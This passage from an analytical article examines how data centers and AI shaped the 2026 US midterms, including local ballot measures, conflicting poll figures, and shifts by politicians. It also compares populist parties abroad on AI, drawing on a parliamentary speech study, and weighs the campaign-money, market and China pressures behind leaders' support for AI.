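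Lundry, who built an online tracker of the results, counted more broadly and found 47 measures in ten states, with the same lone exception. About 260,000 people voted on them, and 73% of the votes went to the side favoring restriction. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council rezoned about 546 acres for data centers in February, and residents gathered signatures to force a vote. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned all four rezonings by about 80%.

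Opposition was stronger when measures were more directly about data centers. The side favoring restriction averaged 81% in advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers at all, 78% for bans on data centers of any size and about 71% for bans above a certain size. Procedural rules that never mentioned data centers, such as requiring a public vote on big developments, averaged 51%. In a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters, opposition also rose the closer the data centers were. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

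These places were not a random sample of the country. Most measures reach a local ballot because a project is planned nearby or opponents have collected signatures, so opponents were likely to do well. Ohio alone accounted for 21 of the 47. Still, exit polls found similar opposition nationally. In the poll CBS News reported, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans.

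Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between the Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions. A Republican in such a town could vote against the data center and for Republican candidates on the same ballot. The local vote may have taken some of the pressure off a party whose leader promotes AI.

### How 56% and 1% can both be right

Pollsters gave wildly different answers on whether AI and data centers affected votes for national office.

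| Survey | What voters chose or rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were crucial | About 25% |
| NBC News poll, October | Data centers were the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| TrueDot.ai, October | Data centers were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove their vote | 1% |

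The first two results barely disagree. NBC's 56% combines the 23% who called the issue crucial, which is about the AP's figure, with the 33% who called it a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but this is probably not independent confirmation, since the networks have long shared an exit poll.

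Results differ widely between surveys that let people rate each issue and surveys that make them pick one. In NBC's exit poll, 90% of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the Iran war, 73% immigration enforcement and 56% AI and data centers. These figures add up to 382%, so the average voter counted nearly four of the five as crucial or major. If every voter cared most about corruption, second about prices and third about data centers, all of them could rate data centers as crucial or major, but none would pick data centers as their top issue.

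Even on a single issue, the wording and order of poll questions can affect the result. TrueDot split its 1,952 registered voters at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote.

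Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points between two halves of that size, so the 24-point difference must come from the wording. The direct question implies that there was some influence, and many people will report one out of politeness. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably prefer the lower number, but the random split keeps the comparison fair. The 33% is the more believable figure, though people often don't know why they voted as they did.

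Cygnal's 1% is the hardest figure to interpret. Buchanan, the firm's founder, gave it in a webinar as the share for "AI", the bottom option on the list. A voter angry about an electricity bill would probably have chosen the cost of living. Cygnal also treats the subject as more important than 1% implies. In August, Cygnal's *Poll* (2026) listed data centers among the forces shaping the electorate, and Cygnal's *National Voter Briefing* (2026) found that 86% of voters wanted laws making AI data centers pay for their own grid expansion. In the survey with the 1% figure, voters put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries Democrats should crack down on.

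Few people voted on AI itself, but many disliked data centers and connected them with issues they did vote on. Lundry calls data centers the part of an affordability election that voters could see. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23% cited the data centers themselves. Democratic campaigns used data centers to talk about favoritism and prices. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham with ads that called her "Data Center Darline" and presented her as caring more about Trump's data centers than living costs.

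### Did data centers change who won?

A complaint punishes a party only if it turns away people who would otherwise have voted for it. CBS News reported that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed data centers and still predominantly voted Republican. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) describes a Hart Research poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among voters in battleground races. Climate Power, the advocacy group that publicized the poll, campaigns on energy and has an interest in the result. The advantage also doesn't show that anybody switched parties over the issue.

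Ohio is the best place to look for such switching. The Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted there by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers". Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so about 2.5% of Ohio's voters would have had to switch because of data centers to decide the race. Nationally, only 3% of respondents to TrueDot's survey named data centers as their top issue, and many of them were presumably Democrats already. But Ohioans probably cared more than most, since 71% favored a temporary ban on new data centers in an October poll by Bowling Green State University. Some people may also switch over an issue that is only their second or third concern. Data centers could have decided the race, but nobody has shown that they did.

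Republicans had many reasons to lose besides AI. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* found Democrats ahead by 11 points in July, when Trump's approval was 39%. The AP Voter Poll found most voters exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes a coalition that opposed Trump but disagreed about which issues mattered most.

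One piece of evidence against any effect is that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't, according to Reason. The magazine still argued that data centers had hurt Trump and his party. It attributed the Democrats' results to Republican candidates also turning against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Another possibility is that campaigns advertise most in close races, so candidates with data center ads would have smaller margins regardless of the ads' effect.

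### Newsweek's count of defeated AI boosters

The boldest claim that voters punished support for AI came the day after the election, when Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that the lawmakers most in favor of AI were the most likely to lose. The magazine had used votes and public statements to score every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by then, 13 (87%) were boosters.

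That percentage means little without the base rate, which is the share of boosters among all House Republicans who ran again. Newsweek's article doesn't give it. The table shows what the 13 and the 2 would imply under three assumed base rates, supposing that 200 House Republicans sought re-election. The last column gives the chance of at least 13 boosters among 15 losers if support for AI had made no difference.

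| Assumed share of boosters | Boosters who lost | Others who lost | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 13 of 120 (10.8%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | About 3% |
| 75% | 13 of 150 (8.7%) | 2 of 50 (4.0%) | About 24% |
| 87% | 13 of 174 (7.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | About 69% |

If 60% of House Republicans were boosters, boosters were four times as likely to lose as other Republicans, which would be hard to put down to luck. If 87% were, the two groups lost at about the same rate. The only relevant figure Newsweek published is the average score on data centers, which was 3.64 for Republicans and 1.97 for Democrats. The Republican average could mean that all of them scored 3.64, above the midpoint of 3, or that only about a third were above it, with scores of 5, while the rest scored 3.

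Most of the defeated boosters also held competitive seats. Nine of the 13 had won by fewer than six points in 2024, including Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa, who won by 799 votes. The other four, including Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Ann Wagner of Missouri, had won by between 10 and 13 points. Republicans won the national House vote that year by nearly three points, and Cygnal's August poll had Democrats ahead by seven. A uniform swing of about ten points would have defeated all nine regardless of AI and put the other four in danger. Some states have since redrawn their districts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that support for AI explains little about the defeats.

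A proper test would compare Republicans who won by similar margins in 2024 but had different AI scores. If the boosters in that comparison lost more often than the skeptics, the result would support Newsweek's claim.

Newsweek says that two of the five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", were boosters, but two of five is 40%. The 60% seems to include Graham, whom the magazine mentions because she received more money from the industry's allies than any other candidate, not because of her score. At 40%, boosters would be a minority of the defeated senators, though five people are too few to support a conclusion either way.

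### The politicians who moved

Some politicians changed position before the midterm votes were counted, though they had little time to do so. In December 2025, only 43% of Americans had heard at least something about data centers, according to Navigator Research's *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (2026). The first electoral warning had come in November 2025, when Democrats won in Virginia and New Jersey and, on the same day, took two seats on the Georgia commission that regulates electricity prices. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, connected all three results to data centers.

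**Greg Abbott**, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the global center for Google's AI data centers. In the 2026 campaign his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, accused him of "backpedaling" and called it "an election time political ploy", according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Mamo also thought that Abbott had become more skeptical as the election approached. Abbott had limited room to change the law because the Texas legislature meets in regular session in odd-numbered years. Hinojosa promised to halt new approvals, and she won.

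**Josh Shapiro**, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, welcomed Amazon's plan to spend $20 billion on data centers in his state in June 2025. In his February 2026 budget address he called on developers to bring their own power or pay for it, hire local workers and consult communities, and tied the state's support to those standards. Mamo noticed Shapiro, too, becoming more skeptical during the campaign, but had not seen the governor's internal polling. Shapiro won another term.

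**Jon Husted** recruited data centers to Ohio before he entered the Senate in January 2025. In August 2026 a memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". He responded with the Ratepayer Protection Act, the bill on grid costs that failed in the Senate. Brown's ads still attacked him for giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies.

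David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor of Wisconsin, moved furthest. He began the campaign opposed to any moratorium, but under pressure from his Republican opponent he came to support one, as well as abolishing the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, and he won. His case shows that the pressure didn't come only from the left.

Two national Republicans, John Thune and JD Vance, shifted their positions though neither was on the ballot. As Senate leader, Thune had an interest in his colleagues' re-election, though his own seat was not up until 2028. During the campaign, he and Vance accepted that data centers would be built and floated ideas, such as the centers supplying their own power, that did not commit the government to any action.

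Mike Rogers lost the Michigan Senate race to Abdul El-Sayed, but his defeat is poor evidence about whether data centers swayed voters, because foreign policy was also prominent in that contest.

### What distinguished them

The most obvious thing the politicians who changed position had in common was a close race. Husted and Crowley both faced strong opponents who used data centers against them. This fits what Feigenbaum and Hall found about votes on trade. Trump, who was not on the ballot, made a concession on electricity in October but was promoting AI as strongly as ever after the midterms.

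Having the power to decide may matter as much. Governors can change tax breaks and state permits, and voters seem to look to them first. Climate Power's *Polling Memo* (2026) reports a survey in which 5,428 people chose between pairs of politicians to protect communities from data centers. They chose "your governor" in 66% of the pairings that included this option, compared with 44% for the Trump administration. The group has a cause to promote, but its poll is consistent with governors and candidates for governor having changed the most specific policies, such as taxes and moratoriums.

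Voters overruled local officials who did not change position, including the council in Wilmington. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, threw out their village's agreement with the developer EdgeConneX, also by about 80%.

Changing position on AI didn't clearly help candidates. Among those who did, Abbott and Husted lost while Shapiro and Crowley won, so the results followed party lines. A late change may even have hurt, since Hinojosa could attack Abbott both for his past support and for abandoning it. Merkel's sudden turn against nuclear power similarly failed to save her party in Baden-Württemberg. However, Abbott and Husted might have lost by more if they had stood firm.

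Each of these politicians changed position on who pays for data centers' electricity, where the centers are built or how fast they go up, but none turned against AI or offered new protection to workers whom software might replace. Apart from Vance, they are also a poor sample of populists. Most are conventional politicians who had welcomed data centers as they would any large investment, so they risked less of their reputation than a leader who has made AI central to his program.

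The election made state restrictions more likely. Democrats who had promised moratoriums won the governorships of Georgia, Ohio and Texas (Mansoor, 2026, *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*). Data Center Watch, a project that tracks opposition to construction, found that 32 of the 34 winners in governor's races the AP had called supported stronger regulation, and 12 of them supported bans or moratoriums. OpenAI responded on November 5 by publishing new commitments to the communities where it builds and asking lawmakers for "clear rules".

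Candidates may soften their promises in office. Two days after the election, Crowley told the Associated Press he was considering concessions such as disclosure of water and energy use, community support for each project, and protection for ratepayers and taxpayers from energy costs. A moratorium wasn't among his examples.

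## Do populists outside the United States take the same side on AI?

Right-wing populists outside the United States have mostly sided with AI too, while the radical left has been its main opponent. The best evidence comes from 1,514,950 parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected for *Meeting the Coming Wave*. The speeches were given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of India, Argentina, Italy, France and the United Kingdom.

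The study groups parties into families such as radical right and radical left, not by whether they are populist. Most right-wing populist parties in Europe belong to the radical right. The radical left is more mixed, because it includes old communist parties as well as populists.

### How the researchers found and coded the speeches

Legislators rarely talk about AI and work, so the researchers searched in two stages. They first used word lists in many languages, covering AI, automation and algorithms, to find 19,411 speeches. They then used a large language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to select the ones that connected the technology to employment, wages, skills, control over workers or broader matters such as productivity. That left 5,317 speeches, or about one in 285 of all those searched.

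The model labeled each speech for its diagnosis, meaning whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for work, and for the response the speaker proposed. There were four kinds of response:

- Enablement and investment means helping firms and public services adopt AI, or paying for infrastructure and research.
- Regulation and restriction covers workers' rights over automated decisions, limits on surveillance, moratoriums and taxes on robots.
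- Training includes reskilling and teaching people to use AI.
- Compensation covers unemployment insurance, redistribution, shorter working hours and basic income.

A speech could have two diagnoses and two responses. The model was not given the speaker's party or whether that party was in government. This reduced the risk that it would label speeches by reputation, though many speakers reveal their party in what they say.

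The lead human coder checked 538 speeches and agreed with the model 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. On 190 speeches chosen to be difficult, a second coder agreed 85.8% of the time. Neither check could detect speeches that the word lists had missed, such as one about call center layoffs that never mentioned the software behind them.

### What parties proposed

Enablement and investment made up 55.2% of the responses speakers proposed, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. Compensation came up only about 125 times in more than three years across all 33 parliaments.

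The share for regulation overstates how much legislators wanted to protect jobs. Safeguards against job displacement made up 27.2% of the proposals for regulation, or about 6% of all the responses. The largest group (36.1%) concerned copyright, the creative industries and the media. The researchers regard this grouping by topic as exploratory, so the 6% is a rough figure.

The party families differed most in their diagnosis. For speeches with a clear diagnosis, the table gives the estimated share that mentioned each one. A speech could mention both.

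| Party family | AI as a threat to work | AI as an opportunity | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third | Regulation and restriction |
| Greens | More often than opportunity | Less often than threat | Evenly split between regulation and enablement |
| Social democrats | About as often as opportunity | About as often as threat | Enablement |
| Christian democrats, liberals, conservatives, radical right | About a third | 80% to 86% | Enablement |

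These estimates come from a statistical model that separates the effect of a party's family from the effects of its country and the year:

logit(p) = α + year + family + country + party

Here p is the probability that a speech contains a given diagnosis or response, and the logit is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). Without the country term, one parliament with many speeches could distort the result for a whole family. Singapore and Taiwan discussed AI and work the most, but leaving them out did not change the pattern.

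The radical right's position is surprising, because workers exposed to automation have been more likely to vote for radical right parties. Speakers from these parties mentioned threats from AI only slightly more often than speakers from other right-wing parties did. Chueri and Törnberg think parties fit a new issue into the arguments they already use. A nationalist party can easily argue that the country must not fall behind its rivals, whereas rules about employers and trade unions have little to do with its usual message. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

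The share of speeches about AI and work rose from about 0.2% in 2023 to about 0.6% in early 2026. Parties have said so little about the issue that they can still change position without contradicting much of their record.

### What speeches can't show about policy

A party's speeches show what it wants people to hear, but the laws it passes also depend on coalition partners, courts, employers and civil servants. A party that praised AI in ten debates and then voted to limit automated dismissals would look like a supporter of adoption in this data. The study covers only full-chamber debates, so it leaves out committees, campaign rallies and social media, where Trump has announced most of his positions on AI.

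The speeches are more useful for showing which complaints politicians choose to raise. If the radical right rarely says AI threatens jobs, its supporters will hear that argument mainly from parties they distrust.

Individual governments complicate the pattern, because some of them promote AI and still protect particular workers from it.

### India's ban on driverless cars

Narendra Modi's government in India has strongly promoted AI. In March 2024 it approved a program worth about $1.25 billion to expand computing power, research and training. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Modi said that technology changes the nature of work but does not make work disappear.

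His transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, had taken the opposite view of one use of AI, driverless cars. In 2017 Gadkari said the government would not allow them in a country with unemployment, and in December 2023 he repeated that he would never let them in because they would take drivers' jobs.

The government gave up little by taking this position. No company was running a driverless taxi service in India, and drivers' wages were low enough that firms had little reason to replace them. But India has millions of drivers, and they can stop the country's freight. In January 2024, weeks after Gadkari's second statement, truck drivers went on strike over harsher penalties for hit-and-run accidents, and the government agreed to consult them before enforcing the new rule. As with the farm laws, the government gave way to people who knew how a policy would affect their income.

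Gadkari's refusal resembles Trump's support for the dockworkers more than a change of mind about AI, because the government had never promoted driverless cars. It was not a response to general fear of AI, which is less common in India than in the West. The Tony Blair Institute reports that 76% of Indians trust AI, and an Indian leader who promotes it risks less conflict with his voters than Trump does.

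### Milei and Meloni

Javier Milei, who became president of Argentina in December 2023, has gone further than Modi in courting AI companies. He met Altman, Musk and other technology executives during his first year, and in December 2024 he announced a nuclear power plan that he linked to AI's electricity needs. In October 2025 OpenAI and an energy company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a data center project in Argentina worth up to $25 billion. Milei's 2024 reform law also lengthened the trial period for new employees from three months to six, making them easier to dismiss.

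Milei's populism makes this easy to defend. The elite he attacks is "la casta", the political caste of career politicians, union bosses and businesses that live off the state, so he can present a foreign investor who wants lower taxes and fewer rules as being on the people's side. The left-wing Spanish party Podemos used the same word a decade earlier, but its "casta" included bankers and large companies, so it would also cover AI companies.

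Giorgia Meloni, who leads the radical-right party Brothers of Italy and became Italy's prime minister in October 2022, has been more worried about AI's effect on work. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, she warned that AI could replace human intellect, as earlier machines had replaced physical labor. She made AI a theme of Italy's 2024 presidency of the G7, a group of large advanced economies.

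In September 2025 the Italian parliament passed the Meloni government's AI law, which allows up to €1 billion of investment in AI and related technologies. The law requires employers to disclose their use of AI to workers and sets up an observatory to study AI's effects on employment. In professions such as law and accounting, it restricts AI to a supporting role and requires human work to remain the larger part of what a professional provides.

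That last rule protects office workers from replacement more directly than anything Trump has offered. But Italian professions have strong official bodies that have long defended their members against competition, so lobbying may explain the rule better than public anger does. The rule is a concession in a law that also funds AI development. This combination suggests that a right-wing populist in power can protect some workers from AI without turning against the technology, at least where the protected group is small and well organized.

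### Reform UK

Nigel Farage's Reform UK, Britain's best-known right-wing populist party, was in opposition in December 2026, when Andy Burnham of the Labour Party was prime minister. Reform had led the polls for over a year before Burnham took office, according to Brookings' *Back to the future*, and it has run several English county councils since 2025. It has little responsibility for national AI policy and a good chance of governing, so it could attack AI with little political risk.

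British voters would probably be receptive to populists who opposed AI. The Tony Blair Institute found that 45% of British adults saw AI as a risk to society and 16% as an opportunity. *The Centre Cannot Hold* (ThinkLabour, Weir and Cridland, 2026) reports a poll in which 39% of Britons opposed a data center in their area, 20% supported one and 33% were neutral. ThinkLabour is sympathetic to the governing party, but the question was worded fairly neutrally, describing data centers as buildings that store and run websites, streaming and AI.

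Reform has instead treated AI as a way to shrink the state. The Register's *Tony Blair and the Reform party both want AI in government* reports that in May 2026 Danny Kruger, a Reform member of Parliament, published an essay arguing that AI would transform government, and that the party called for mass job cuts in the public sector. Kruger's *Storm and Sunshine* (2025) had already promised substantial reductions in a civil service of more than 500,000 people, so the cuts did not depend on AI. Civil servants are a convenient group for Reform to replace with software because the party presents them as part of the problem rather than as ordinary workers who need protection.

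Reform's wider position on employment supports the same conclusion. In February 2026 its deputy leader, Richard Tice, promised to scrap new employment rights, which he said destroyed jobs, according to Morning Star's *Reform 'declares war' on workers*. The left-wing newspaper is hostile to Reform, but it quotes Tice directly. A party that wants fewer rules on dismissal would find it awkward to demand special rules for dismissals caused by AI.

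Reform UK blames climate policy for high energy bills and treats data centers as a reason to abandon that policy, though electricity could have given the party an easier argument against AI, as it did for Democrats in the United States. Tice is among the politicians who have used AI's demand for power to attack the government's clean-energy goals, according to Takver's *AI vs. Net Zero*, an article for the climate campaign site DeSmog. Reform's *Our Pledges To You* promises to cut household energy bills by £250 a year by removing carbon costs, other policy costs and sales tax. None of the party's first four pledges, on education, energy, migrant boats and tax, concerns AI.

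Reform knows how to use local anger at construction. Tice told Parliament that very large solar farms were "so unfair" to people living near them. Yet the party has admitted that it can't block solar farms the government has approved unless it wins a general election, as Earl (2026) reported in *Farage can't block Labour's mega solar farms, Reform energy chief admits*. Reform could make the same complaint about data centers. It seems to choose its targets based on whose project it is, since solar farms are part of a climate policy it already opposes.

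Left populists have more to gain from the issue in Britain. Zack Polanski won the leadership of the Green Party in 2025 on a promise of "eco-populism", and in ThinkLabour's poll 56% of Green voters opposed a local data center, with 41% of all Green voters strongly opposed. Labour voters were the most likely to be in favor, at 27%. ThinkLabour worries most about socially liberal, left-wing voters whom Burnham had won back to Labour. Over half of them opposed a local data center, and few would change their minds in return for jobs or lower bills.

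Burnham's government still supports building data centers, with conditions. In September he refused to back a pause on new ones, although a report by the research group Verdant estimated that they would create only a quarter of the jobs projected by the industry body techUK (Stan, 2026, *Burnham won't pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed*). In November his chancellor, John Healey, said he would back data centers that provided community benefits, and warned against a "free-for-all" (Jarvis, 2026, *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"*). When Burnham took office, his team was reportedly skeptical about courting American technology companies and about self-driving cars (Ali, 2026, *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham's biggest priorities*). A conventional government can therefore reach a position close to Trump's in October 2026, supporting construction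 if the companies give something back.

### Is it easier to oppose AI from opposition?

Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to propose policies to enable it, even after accounting for party family, country and year. Opposition parties talked more about threats and regulation. Ministers have to announce budgets and national strategies, so some of this difference would appear even if taking office changed nobody's opinion.

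The study compares different parties, so it can't show that entering government changes a party's position. A better test would compare the same party in and out of office. The Dutch Party for Freedom, for example, joined a government in July 2024 and left it in June 2025. But the 5,317 speeches come from parliaments with 936 parties, an average of fewer than six speeches per party, which is too few to detect a change in most of them.

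Being out of power isn't enough to turn the radical right against AI. Alternative for Germany, Vox in Spain and the National Rally in France were all outside national government throughout the study period, yet radical-right parties as a group were about as favorable to AI as the mainstream right. Even if being in opposition made these parties much freer to attack AI, few had done so by April 2026.

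The left does not always go quiet about AI once it is in government. In 2021 Spain's labor minister, Yolanda Díaz, introduced a rule that companies must tell workers' representatives how algorithms and AI systems make decisions affecting their working conditions. Díaz was part of Unidas Podemos, an alliance that included Podemos and was the junior partner in a coalition with the Socialists. Governing may have moderated the left's demands, since the rule requires disclosure and bans nothing, but the left still used its power to regulate. Spain's parliament also remained among the most inclined to describe AI as a threat to work.

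Ideology therefore seems to matter more than being in office, and Chueri and Törnberg conclude the same from the large gaps between party families. Being in office probably matters more for how hard it would be to change position. Reform could start attacking AI with one speech, whereas Milei would have to turn away investors he had invited. The speeches also date from years when no country had suffered mass job losses from AI, so praising it had lost the radical right few votes. Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible job losses could give those parties a reason to use fear of AI in a nationalist campaign.

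## Why do leaders keep backing an unpopular technology?

Right-wing populists mostly promote AI even where many of their voters fear it, so other pressures may outweigh voters' fear. Companies can offer or withhold campaign money, investors can sell shares, and a slowdown might let China take the lead. Some leaders also have friends or relatives with money in the industry, and Trump can't run for president again.

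### Campaign money

An American can give a candidate only $3,500 per election. Super PACs, which campaign independently of candidates, can accept contributions of any size, according to *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

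Part of that money came from people who want more regulation. Public First, a network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Its rival Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light rules and a national law that overrides state ones. Leading the Future's main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI.

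Campaign money can help friendly candidates win and make other politicians afraid to oppose the donors. Both AI networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 and took credit when Sherrod Brown lost his Senate seat in Ohio. If politicians had come to fear the AI industry in the same way, a party might have kept backing it whatever voters thought.

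AI groups mostly avoided the contests that mattered most. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York, where it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, co-author of a state AI safety law. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, groups linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham in South Carolina, and she lost.

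By October some donors had doubts. Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had set aside for the midterms, according to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026).

The overall win and loss figures are a poor guide to what the money achieved. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that these groups raise their win rate by giving small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake's side won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The losses can also mislead. White's election-night count, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), puts $74.7 million of crypto and AI money on the losing side of competitive races. More than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, and the AI money in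 the defeats she describes totals only about $7 million. That is too little to show whether AI money helps or hurts a candidate.

The industry did better in races that drew less attention. At least nine Democrats backed by technology companies won seats in California's legislature, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026).

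Elon Musk probably matters more to a Republican president than any AI super PAC does. He contributed about $445 million in the 2026 elections, more than five times what all the AI super PACs spent. But he cares about much besides AI, and in September he was among the executives asking for stronger safety measures. A president who wanted his money might not have to oppose every AI rule.

### The stock market and the AI boom

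On November 5, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq, a stock index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%. Seven of the largest technology companies together lost about $1 trillion in value. Mollman reported that investors feared Democrats would slow the construction of data centers. They were particularly worried about Texas, which has 27% of the country's planned data center capacity, because Gina Hinojosa had promised to halt new approvals there. The Nasdaq rose 1.1% the next day.

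Trump blamed the election result for the fall in stocks, and he was probably partly right. But investors had known most of the results since Wednesday morning, and all 11 sectors of the S&P 500 fell, so other worries may have contributed. Dan Ives, a technology investor, thought the market had greatly overreacted.

The episode still shows why reversing course would be risky for a president. Shares fell this far after a few governors-elect promised limits, and a national restriction would be a much bigger shock. Trump could blame the Democrats for the fall on November 5, but he could not blame anyone else for a crash that followed his own order.

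AI spending also supports economic growth, though economists disagree about how much. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026 and business investment at 12.7%, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). In *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, the asset manager Apollo attributed about two-thirds of growth over three quarters to AI investment.

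Estimates that account for imports are much lower. If an American company buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $100,000, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP, so the purchase adds nothing to American output. Apollo's figure seems to count the investment without the imports. Menzie Chinn found in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that AI-related investment and AI-related imports made contributions of about equal size to the growth figures.

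Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom. By this estimate, data center construction and equipment alone raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the effect of rising share prices, which make shareholders richer and more willing to spend, the boom raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

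Furman expects these effects to roughly reverse if the boom ends, faster than they built up. Unemployment would rise from 4.0% to about 4.3%. On the estimate behind Hall's two-point threshold, that would lower the Republican vote by only about 0.3 points. The loss could be larger, because this is one model and a panic could spread beyond AI companies. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, is more worried because he thinks stock gains are driving consumer spending.

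An end to the boom would also help some industries, including home building. Housing investment fell 3.3% in the third quarter while data centers competed with home builders for workers and materials. Some data center construction workers would go back to building houses.

Trump may value the AI boom for political reasons that GDP figures don't capture. The economist Paul Krugman, a fierce critic of Trump, argued in September 2026 that AI was the only thing the president had left (*Why Is Trump Still Boosting AI?*). Tariffs had raised prices without producing the promised boom in "manly" jobs, and the Iran war had pushed diesel above $6 a gallon. AI was bringing investment and supporting share prices, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had begun to claim that it would end inflation and fix the budget deficit.

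This helps explain why Trump held on as AI became less popular, but not why he chose AI in the first place. He was already promoting data centers in his first week back in office, before his tariffs could have disappointed anyone. Krugman also thinks the boom has become a liability, so his account works only if Trump misjudged his own interests. He may have, but a simpler explanation is that Trump expects voters to care more about their retirement savings than about AI.

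Political scientists call this kind of influence structural power. A government that depends on certain companies' investment has reason to protect them even if they never lobby. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan on Viktor Orbán's Hungary. Many Hungarians resented foreign banks after the financial crisis, and Orbán imposed punishing taxes on them. But he kept his government's informal bargains with German car companies, whose factories were central to Hungary's growth.

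A populist can therefore attack big business and still spare the companies his economy depends on. AI companies are in a similar position to Hungary's carmakers, although Furman's estimates suggest that the American economy depends on them less than the headlines imply. Trump's choices will depend on how much he believes the economy depends on them.

### Rivalry with China

If the United States restricted AI and China didn't, Chinese companies might overtake American ones, and the president who imposed the limits would probably get the blame. This argument especially suits nationalists because it lets them present support for very rich companies as defense of the country. Trump used it against the testing order in May and against a slowdown in September. According to Frey, a similar fear of France helped turn British rulers against the machine breakers.

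But Trump has not treated the AI race with China as an overriding concern. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips, which are among the most useful for AI, to approved customers in China in return for 25% of the revenue. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but a president who thought the race would decide the country's future might have been more reluctant to supply China.

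The argument is strongest against limits on data centers or on training advanced models. It is much weaker against a law that makes companies report layoffs caused by AI, or a tax that pays for retraining, because neither would do much to slow research. A leader could accept those measures and still claim to be racing China.

The argument that data centers are necessary to beat China doesn't seem to win many voters either. A Republican operative quoted in MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) made that argument, but said the party's most popular answer was that companies could build data centers if they paid for their own energy.

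### Personal ties

Trump has unusually close ties to the AI industry. Krugman, citing former labor secretary Robert Reich, points out that members of Trump's family have financial stakes in it. The heads of Nvidia, Meta and the chipmaker AMD sit on his council of science advisers. According to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), technology companies gave seven-figure sums to his inauguration and most of the money for his $300 million White House ballroom, and his administration later dropped investigations into some of them.

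Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, and the timing of the gifts doesn't prove that they caused the decisions. The better evidence is that Trump postponed the testing order after calls from the industry, which shows that access can affect policy within days. He might still have supported AI without that access, because he had other reasons to.

Ties to the industry also don't protect every company in it, as the June action against Anthropic showed. A president who acted against one AI company might act against others if he found it useful.

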